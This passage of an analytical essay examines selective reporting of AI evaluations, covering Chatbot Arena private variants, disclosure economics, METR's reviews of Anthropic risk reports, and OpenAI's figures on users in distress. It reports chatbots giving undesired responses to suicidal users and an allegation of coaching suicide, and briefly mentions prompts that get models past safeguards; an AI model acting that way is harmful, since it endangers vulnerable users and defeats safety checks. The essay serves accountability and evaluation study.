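
So if a model should have failed, a developer that needs only one good result to publish will still get one 83% of the time.

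The effect on a reader depends on what the reader knows about the other four tests. Suppose a safe model would pass each test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30%, and the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the developer ran a single test and the model passed, the probability that it is safe rises to 75%. If the developer ran five tests and would have published any pass, the probability is only about 55%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. If the reader sees the whole record of one pass and four failures, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

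The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Tests of the same model often share weaknesses, and if all five always agreed, the chance of a misleading pass would stay at 30%. For real sets of tests, the chance will usually fall between the two figures. A developer could promise in advance to release the model only if it passes all five. The dangerous model would then be released 0.2% of the time, but the safe one would be held back 41% of the time. Some room for judgement about individual failures is therefore reasonable, provided readers can see those failures.

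Reporting only the best of several scores inflates results in the same way. Suppose five versions of a model are equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%, and the developer tests each version on its own sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer can expect to report 64%. With 27 versions, the expected best score is 67%. An ordinary error bar doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the developer had tested only one version.

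### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chat models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates players' strength from head-to-head contests. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

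*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies use the site before they release a model. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models, which they disclose in the paper. They became suspicious when the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its rivals. When they asked the operators in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once.

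The researchers then assembled data on two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

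These counts show that Meta could select among variants, but not how much it gained by doing so, because the researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores. To estimate the possible gain, they simulated a company that keeps the best of several variants with an average score of 1,200. They report in one place that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, and the second about 27. The simulation is therefore good evidence that selection raises scores, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

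The researchers also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two variants of a larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

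LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, so the 100-point gain had nothing to do with the real site. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points once the winner had 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said the difference between the two identical copies was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped.

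That last point is correct, but it doesn't rebut the criticism. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the 17-point gap between the copies is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. Identical models should differ by about this much. But a company that can publish only its highest score gains from this noise, by about 6 points on average with two copies and about 22 with 27. LMArena's estimate is smaller, presumably because more votes reduce the noise.

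Fresh votes do help, though how quickly depends on what happens to the old ones. If a variant wins its private contest after *n* votes and then receives *m* more, and the site treats all of them equally, roughly this share of the original bias remains:

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to mark its model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. If the model had already collected 2,000 votes in testing and LMArena kept them, half the bias would remain when LMArena removed the label.

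New votes won't remove the advantage a company gets from picking a variant that voters really do prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that companies did not have equal opportunities to do this. In another of their simulations, a company whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger competitor by entering several models and keeping the best, while the competitor enters one. They also warn that the variant on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use.

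The two sides disagree about whether the opportunities were unequal. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It also says a future version of the policy will state that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing version did not make this clear. The absence of private models from universities fits either account, because a university laboratory has fewer variants to test.

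Private entries give developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they trained models with and without Arena data. The win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mixture. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Still, a developer that repeatedly tests against the same source can tune its models to the test, and its later scores will then overstate their general ability even if it publishes every score.

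Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit companies to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena's plans don't go that far, because it publishes results only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison criticized the operators' first response on this point, arguing that if companies can discard dozens of scores, the public loses a useful signal of how well those companies are building models.

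Chatbot Arena measures popularity, so none of this shows that anyone hid a dangerous result. The case is informative because the tests ran on a public site, where outsiders could detect and count the variants. They could not have done so if a developer had tested the 27 variants on its own computers.

### Why silence is not simply bad news

One might expect readers to protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Economists call the formal version of this idea unravelling. Sanford Grossman set it out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

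Suppose that a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely and higher scores better. Everyone knows that the developer has run the test. It can publish the true score without expense or effort, or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants readers to think as well of the model as possible. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 50, so any developer with a higher score would do better to publish. The remaining silent developers would have scores between 0 and 50, and readers would lower their estimate to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would then publish too, lowering the estimate to 12.5, and so on. In the end, everyone would publish except a developer with a score of zero, who would have nothing to gain. If the argument held in practice, disclosure rules would be unnecessary, because readers' scepticism would be enough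 to make developers publish.

When a developer doesn't report a test result, readers often can't tell whether it has one, a problem Ronald Dye identified in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A developer that withholds a bad score looks the same as one that never ran the test, and assuming the worst about every developer that reports nothing would be unfair to most of them.

The size of the hiding place follows from a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the developer ran no test, and let *t* be the score below which developers stay silent. A silent developer is then one of two kinds. With probability *q* it has no result, and its model's expected score is 50. With probability (1 − *q*)*t*/100 it has a result below *t*, and the expected score is *t*/2. A reader who hears nothing should therefore estimate:

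[50*q* + (1 − *q*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(*t*/100)]

A developer whose score is exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

The probability that a silent developer is hiding a result works out as 1 − √*q*.

| Chance that the developer ran no test (*q*) | Scores below this stay hidden | Chance that silence hides a result |
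|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |

When *q* is one half, a developer whose model scored 5 can stay silent, and readers will treat the model as if it had scored 41. That estimate is correct on average across all silent developers, but it is far too high for the worst models and a little too low for the untested ones, which would have averaged 50. Readers face the same problem with the 813 Chinese model releases that had no safety disclosure, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had results.

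An evaluation inventory works by reducing *q*. If a developer lists a test and its date but withholds the score, readers know that a score exists, so the unravelling argument applies again, even if the inventory contains no sensitive results. A developer may still have a good reason to withhold a score, for instance because it would help someone build a weapon, but developers could also give that reason to hide bad results. They may also avoid tests they expect their models to fail. In the example, readers assume an average score for a model they know is untested, which is better for the developer than publishing a 20. An inventory can't prevent this unless someone also decides which tests developers must run.

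### Do readers draw the right conclusion?

The theory so far assumes that readers work out what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender knew a quality level and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the level. Receivers did better when they guessed accurately, while senders did better when receivers guessed high. Senders always knew the level, so silence could not be explained by a lack of information, as it can in Dye's model, and full unravelling should have followed.

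In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. The researchers also asked players what they believed, and found that senders who expected receivers to guess generously about undisclosed information withheld more. On average, these expectations were accurate. The 2015 version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* attributes the gap between theory and real markets to buyers' failure to infer that missing information is probably unfavourable.

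Even a few trusting readers can stop the unravelling. In the safety test example, suppose everyone knows that the developer ran the test, so *q* is zero. Suppose also that a share *n* of readers take silence to mean an average score of 50, the rest reason correctly, and the developer cares about readers' average opinion. Scores below 100*n*/(1 + *n*) then stay hidden. If half the readers are trusting, the cut-off is 33, about the same as when all readers are rational but think there is a 25% chance that the developer ran no test. Some bad results would therefore stay unpublished even with a complete inventory if many of its readers ignored the entries marked "withheld".

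Jin and colleagues found that players were not sceptical enough about undisclosed values when they did not get repeated feedback about the true ones. Readers of AI evaluations mostly don't get that feedback either, because withheld results seldom come to light. However, regulators and professional analysts who read system cards for a living may well be more suspicious than players in a laboratory. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI evaluations, it may be easier to reduce the number of withheld results than to teach readers how to interpret them.

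### A missing answer in Anthropic's February report

A developer can also report selectively within a single published result, when it summarizes answers in a sentence. METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier AI models, documented an example in a May 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The section assessed the danger that AI could automate research and speed up technology faster than society could adapt. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low, mainly because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to do all its researchers' work.

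For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's automated tests gave only limited support for the conclusion that the model lacked the ability of an entry-level researcher. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. On another, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that ability. Anthropic published both results, so it wasn't hiding tests that were no longer reassuring, but its conclusion now depended heavily on a survey.

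Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The model's system card adds that five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

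METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that, according to Anthropic, one of the 16 respondents never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different", but METR did not accept that this made "none" accurate. An accurate summary would have been that one person did not directly answer, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

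One answer mattered in a survey of only 16 people, almost a third of whom had initially given a worrying answer to this question. It made the difference between a unanimous result and a nearly unanimous one. The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic went back to the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could find misunderstandings that made the model look too capable, but it had no comparable chance of finding misunderstandings among the other 11 that made the model look less capable than it was. METR had no reason to think the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

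METR considered other features of the survey more serious than its small size. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though 40% is far from a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage.

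The questionnaire also told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the heading of the crucial table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could have nudged people towards lower estimates. Its earlier experiments with software developers also led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work. Even an accurate answer would have left a gap in the argument, since AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its overall direction.

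Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure roles to make the survey sample more representative than in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. This was sensible, but it makes the surveys harder to compare. The new group's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity (a median of 100%) were lower than the heavy users' estimates, and a reader can't tell how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from asking different people.

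METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It based this view largely on evidence from outside the original report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

Anthropic's conduct during the review also counts in its favour. It gave METR the survey questions and an account of the follow-ups, and METR could not have found the problem without them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, so it published a second version of its review that assumed the correction and dropped the objection.

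### "Not yet" twice as fast

Six months later, the disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy uses that figure as a threshold. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the work.

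METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

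The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. If an estimate is 1.97 and errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeds two can be close to one half. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but "not yet" suggests the chance was close to zero. Because the estimate was so near the company's own threshold, the omission affected whether the company appeared to have crossed it.

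An evaluation inventory would not have exposed this problem or the one in February, because Anthropic had told readers about both the survey and the estimate of research speed. To catch the problems, readers would have needed the 16 survey answers from before and after the follow-up, and the range around the speed estimate. METR found both problems because it could compare the public wording with material that Anthropic had not published.

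Somebody who read Anthropic's whole 186-page report would have come away with more doubt than somebody who read the one sentence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company acknowledged signs of acceleration in automated research and thought the most serious risks, though still low, had risen since its previous report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, noted that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

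Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". By then METR had also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

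In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. They differed on whether those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

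## What did OpenAI's figures on users in distress show and omit?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress, along with test results for a model it had updated to respond better to these users. The estimates gave outsiders a sense of the problem's scale, but OpenAI left out much of what they would need to check the estimates or tell whether things were improving.

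### The shares and what they count

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI calls this last category emotional reliance, and is mainly concerned about people who become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

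ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the shares into about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional reliance. Some people fall into more than one category, so the total could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million. Futurism's *By the Numbers* instead put the number of people confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, which is double what OpenAI's share implies and equals the sum of the suicide and emotional reliance categories.

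These are also weekly figures, and OpenAI didn't say how many people reappear from one week to the next. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million if they were always the same people to about 62 million if they were different people each week.

OpenAI also estimated shares of messages, but for suicide it used a broader definition than it did for users. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.15% of users had conversations with *explicit* indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Readers therefore can't combine the two figures to work out how many such messages a typical user in this group sends.

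OpenAI's percentages don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That estimate covers a full year, one age group and a much broader condition, so it isn't a baseline for OpenAI's 0.15%, but it does show that many people would be in distress without chatbots. OpenAI could count only users who revealed their distress in a conversation.

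### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so uncommon that small differences in how it measures them can change the results significantly. Suppose 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, are in a crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them will flag 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. More than 60% of the people it flags will not be in a crisis, and it will flag 0.163% of all users, more than twice the share who are in a crisis.

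An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. If *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction is very sensitive to *f*. If 0.163% of users are flagged, assuming that *f* is 0.05% gives an estimated true rate of 0.126%, while assuming that it is 0.15% gives 0.014%, about a ninth as much.

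Measuring *f* precisely requires checking many users. If the true value is 0.1%, checking 10,000 users who are not in distress will reveal about ten false alarms, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. Missed cases are even harder to find. In the example, the detector misses 70 people among the more than 998,000 it does not flag, so reviewers would have to examine about 14,000 unflagged users to find one.

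OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It did not publish its error rates, or say whether 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. If it is the raw share, the true number of people could be far from 560,000. It would be about 180,000 if the detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, or 1.1 million if the detector makes no false alarms but misses half the real cases.

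Readers would need both error rates per user, with a margin of error. If a detector checks each message separately, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per message becomes 0.1% per week for someone who sends 100 messages a week, so heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Error rates by language and age group would also help, since a detector that works well on adults writing in English may do worse on teenagers or in other languages.

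The definitions of distress matter as much as the error rates. OpenAI says it has detailed internal guides to what counts as a sign of it, but its post only summarizes them briefly. Readers would want to know how the guides classify messages from a novelist writing about suicide, or from a parent asking for advice about a suicidal child.

### How much better was the new model?

OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal responses, analysing or rating the models' answers, or advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI also measured live conversations and ran automated tests:

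| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired responses in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August's GPT-5 and then the updated model | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

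All three measures show an improvement, which is some evidence that it is real. A New York Times investigation, republished by the MIT Media Lab, reports that a lab at MIT also found the new model significantly better in conversations imitating mental health crises.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. The falls in the first two rows are relative, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind them. A 65% fall could be from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each got one relevant response a week, 42,000 of those responses would still be bad in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

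The clinicians agreed on 71–77% of ratings, which OpenAI called fair. How good this is depends on the share of responses they judged undesirable. Two clinicians who each judged half of the responses undesirable would agree on 50% by chance, but if each judged a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, which is barely below 71%. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report this share or whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

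The automated scores have a different weakness, which is that the choice of test cases favours a new model over an old one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, says the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly and used AI models to do the grading. Such cases make the tests demanding, but even if two models are equally good overall, the newer one will tend to do better on a set of the older one's failures. The largest gain was on the new mental health test, from 0.273 to 0.926. On the two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890.

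OpenAI said clearly that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. But Willison complained that the company gives "vanishingly little detail" about the tests' contents beyond the category names, so outsiders can't judge how hard or realistic the cases are.

### Adler's case for regular figures

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded to the release in a New York Times essay. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler doubted the claim of mitigation and wanted OpenAI to prove it. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's condensed version of the essay, proposes that the company publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already report regularly on other kinds of safety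 data.

Adler's main criticism of the October figures, as Deepfake Watch quotes it, was that OpenAI had released them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He is right about the shares of users in distress, because a single figure of 0.15% can't show whether the problem is growing, shrinking or staying the same. OpenAI did compare the new model's responses with those of August's model, but that comparison measures how well ChatGPT responds to people in distress rather than how many there are.

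Readers need both, because the number of people who get a bad response depends roughly on three things:

people affected ≈ weekly users × share in distress × rate of bad responses

Even if the rate of bad responses falls by 65%, more people will be affected if the number of users in distress nearly triples. A fall in the share of users in distress could mean that people are getting better, or that they have stopped confiding in a chatbot that keeps referring them to a helpline. Regular reporting would show that the share had changed, but not why.

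OpenAI may not have had a much earlier figure to publish. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' copy of the same New York Times investigation, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress when it began receiving reports of troubling conversations. This explains the missing baseline in October 2025 but not the lack of a second figure since then.

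### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI does not appear to have published new estimates of the three shares or replied directly to Adler's proposal. The closest thing to an answer is a warning in the original post that its methods will change, so later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI could deal with this problem by running the old and new methods on the same week's conversations and publishing both results.

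OpenAI has continued to publish test scores, including unfavourable ones. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), released two weeks after the distress figures, reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than October's model on the mental health and emotional reliance tests. OpenAI also measured undesired responses in live traffic before launch. The new model seemed slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both results and warned of "wide error bars". It gave the direction of each change but not the rates.

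OpenAI added that it continues these live measurements after launch to get more precise results. It therefore collects at least some of the data a regular report would need, from many more conversations than a short trial before release would provide.

Test scores are a poor substitute for this data because the two can differ. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of self-harm test. Its score on one kind, a new one that simulated extended conversations, fell from 0.920 to 0.911. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparities.

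Other updates are even less useful for following a trend. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new shares. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, growth alone would have raised the number of people from 1.2 million to 1.35 million. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm had improved by 50%, but didn't give the starting point. An increase from 40% to 60% would leave four conversations in ten without the intended response, while an increase from 60% to 90% would leave one in ten.

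The best series so far is in the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, which lists six model versions' scores on the same self-harm test. Scores rose from 0.846 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.937 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then stayed about the same for the two GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those in earlier system cards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that its results for users under 18 do not estimate how often problems occur in typical use. Readers can now follow how recent models perform on hard cases, but not how many people are in distress or how often ChatGPT fails them.

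OpenAI's general safety claims are now being disputed in court. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that eight US states sued the company in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who alleges that OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for different age groups lead the industry. Neither Bird's statement nor OpenAI's includes a rate that readers could check.

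### California's annual report

California will soon require some chatbot companies to report a figure regularly, but not one that OpenAI published. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its figures. The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT may well fall within the definition.

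From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing the chatbot from producing responses about it. The office must post data from the reports online. Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for damages.

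The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the operator has improved its detector, or because the chatbot repeatedly shows one person the same message. An operator that fails to notice most people in crisis will report a reassuringly low number. The report also omits the number of users, so readers will have to find it elsewhere to calculate a rate. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report doesn't include the resulting measurements.

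An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made operators report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party, with a published summary of the findings. Legislators removed these requirements before passing the bill. The final law limits the annual report to the listed items, so an operator that wants to disclose its detection figures or error rates will have to publish them separately.

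## What should stay out of public reports, and who should see it?

Developers have five main reasons for withholding evaluation data. Publishing it could help people who are planning harm, spoil later tests by leaking the questions, expose users' private conversations, give away trade secrets, or help rival companies build more powerful models sooner. Each reason justifies withholding some material, but a developer can also use it to hide a merely embarrassing result. The developer can usually address the concern without complete secrecy, by publishing later, publishing only averages or part of the material, or showing it in confidence to someone outside the company.

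### Help for people planning harm

The case for secrecy is strongest for biological weapons. If a model correctly explains how to get past a difficult step in producing a dangerous virus, the transcript would be as useful to an attacker as the model itself, and the developer can't take it back once it is online. Even a vaguer report could alert an attacker to a kind of misuse they hadn't considered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses both dangers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, calling them information hazards and attention hazards.

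The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold harmful instructions, but a summary score carries much less risk. An attacker might use it to choose which model to try, but it doesn't include any instructions. Misuse is therefore a poor reason to withhold the number of questions, the error bar or the average score of human experts.

The Forum sorts information into three tiers. Tier 1 is for publication, and includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, an example question, the main findings and the study's limits. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for the few parties who have to deal with the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. Four invented findings show how the sorting works:

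| Finding | Tier | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| A model scored 62% on a private test of laboratory troubleshooting, and human experts averaged 45% | 1 | The developer might withhold the finding if it confirmed a specific new threat |
| A full account of how one type of attacker could use the model, from the first question to the attack | 2 | It should stay mostly private if the attack could do very great harm |
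| A particular set of tools and prompts raised the model's score by 15 points | 2 | The developer may be able to publish the general approach and the hours of work |
| A specific prompt gets a named model past its safeguards | 3 | The developer can share it more widely after fixing the flaw, or after a set time such as 12 months |

Delaying publication works for the last finding because a fix removes most of the danger. Delay would not help much with instructions for making a virus, which could stay dangerous for decades.

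The third finding is the most contentious. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the experts did not reach a consensus. The STREAM standard asks developers to publish these methods because a low score means little without them. Publishing the general approach and the hours spent on it would give readers part of what they need to interpret a low score, at little risk.

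A more serious difficulty is that the right tier can depend on the result. For example, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to name the models they tested, but to leave out a name if the results would point attackers to an exploitable flaw. It also reports that some experts think developers should be more open when they claim a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This difference makes sense for security, since an account of failed attempts contains less that an attacker could use. But it also makes reporting selective, because developers would publish the least detail about the most alarming results.

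Readers can allow for this if they know the rule beforehand and can see every test listed in an evaluation inventory. If an entry is marked "withheld until we fix a flaw, or until 1 December", they know that something went wrong and can check after that date whether the developer kept its promise.

### Leaked questions and private conversations

Secrecy about test questions protects the test. Suppose that a model can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions, but its training data contained a fifth of the test and it has memorized those answers. Its score will be:

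0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

If published test prompts leak into a model's training data, the model looks more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. A leak is worse for a test of refusals because it makes the model look safer than it is. A model that has learned to refuse the published prompts may still answer new ones.

This is a reason to withhold the questions, but not the scores and settings, which don't reveal them. A developer can also publish item-level results under code numbers, so that outsiders can compare two models question by question without seeing the questions. It can publish a random tenth of the test and stop using those questions. Cutting a test from 200 questions to 180 raises the standard error by only about 5%. The choice has to be random, or the developer could pick examples that make the test look harder than it is. Once models answer nearly everything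 correctly, there is little reason to keep the remaining questions secret, and the developer can release them unless the content is dangerous in itself. Until then, an outside evaluator could run the secret questions and confirm the score.

Publishing averages is the best way to address privacy concerns. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania identifies nobody. Finer breakdowns might, because in a country with 3,000 users the same share would be about two people. A developer can merge small groups or leave out counts below a minimum, as long as readers can't recover a missing count by subtracting the others from the total. The figures OpenAI left out in October 2025, such as its detector's error rates and the rates behind the 65% fall in bad responses, are all averages over many people, so privacy was no obstacle to publishing them.

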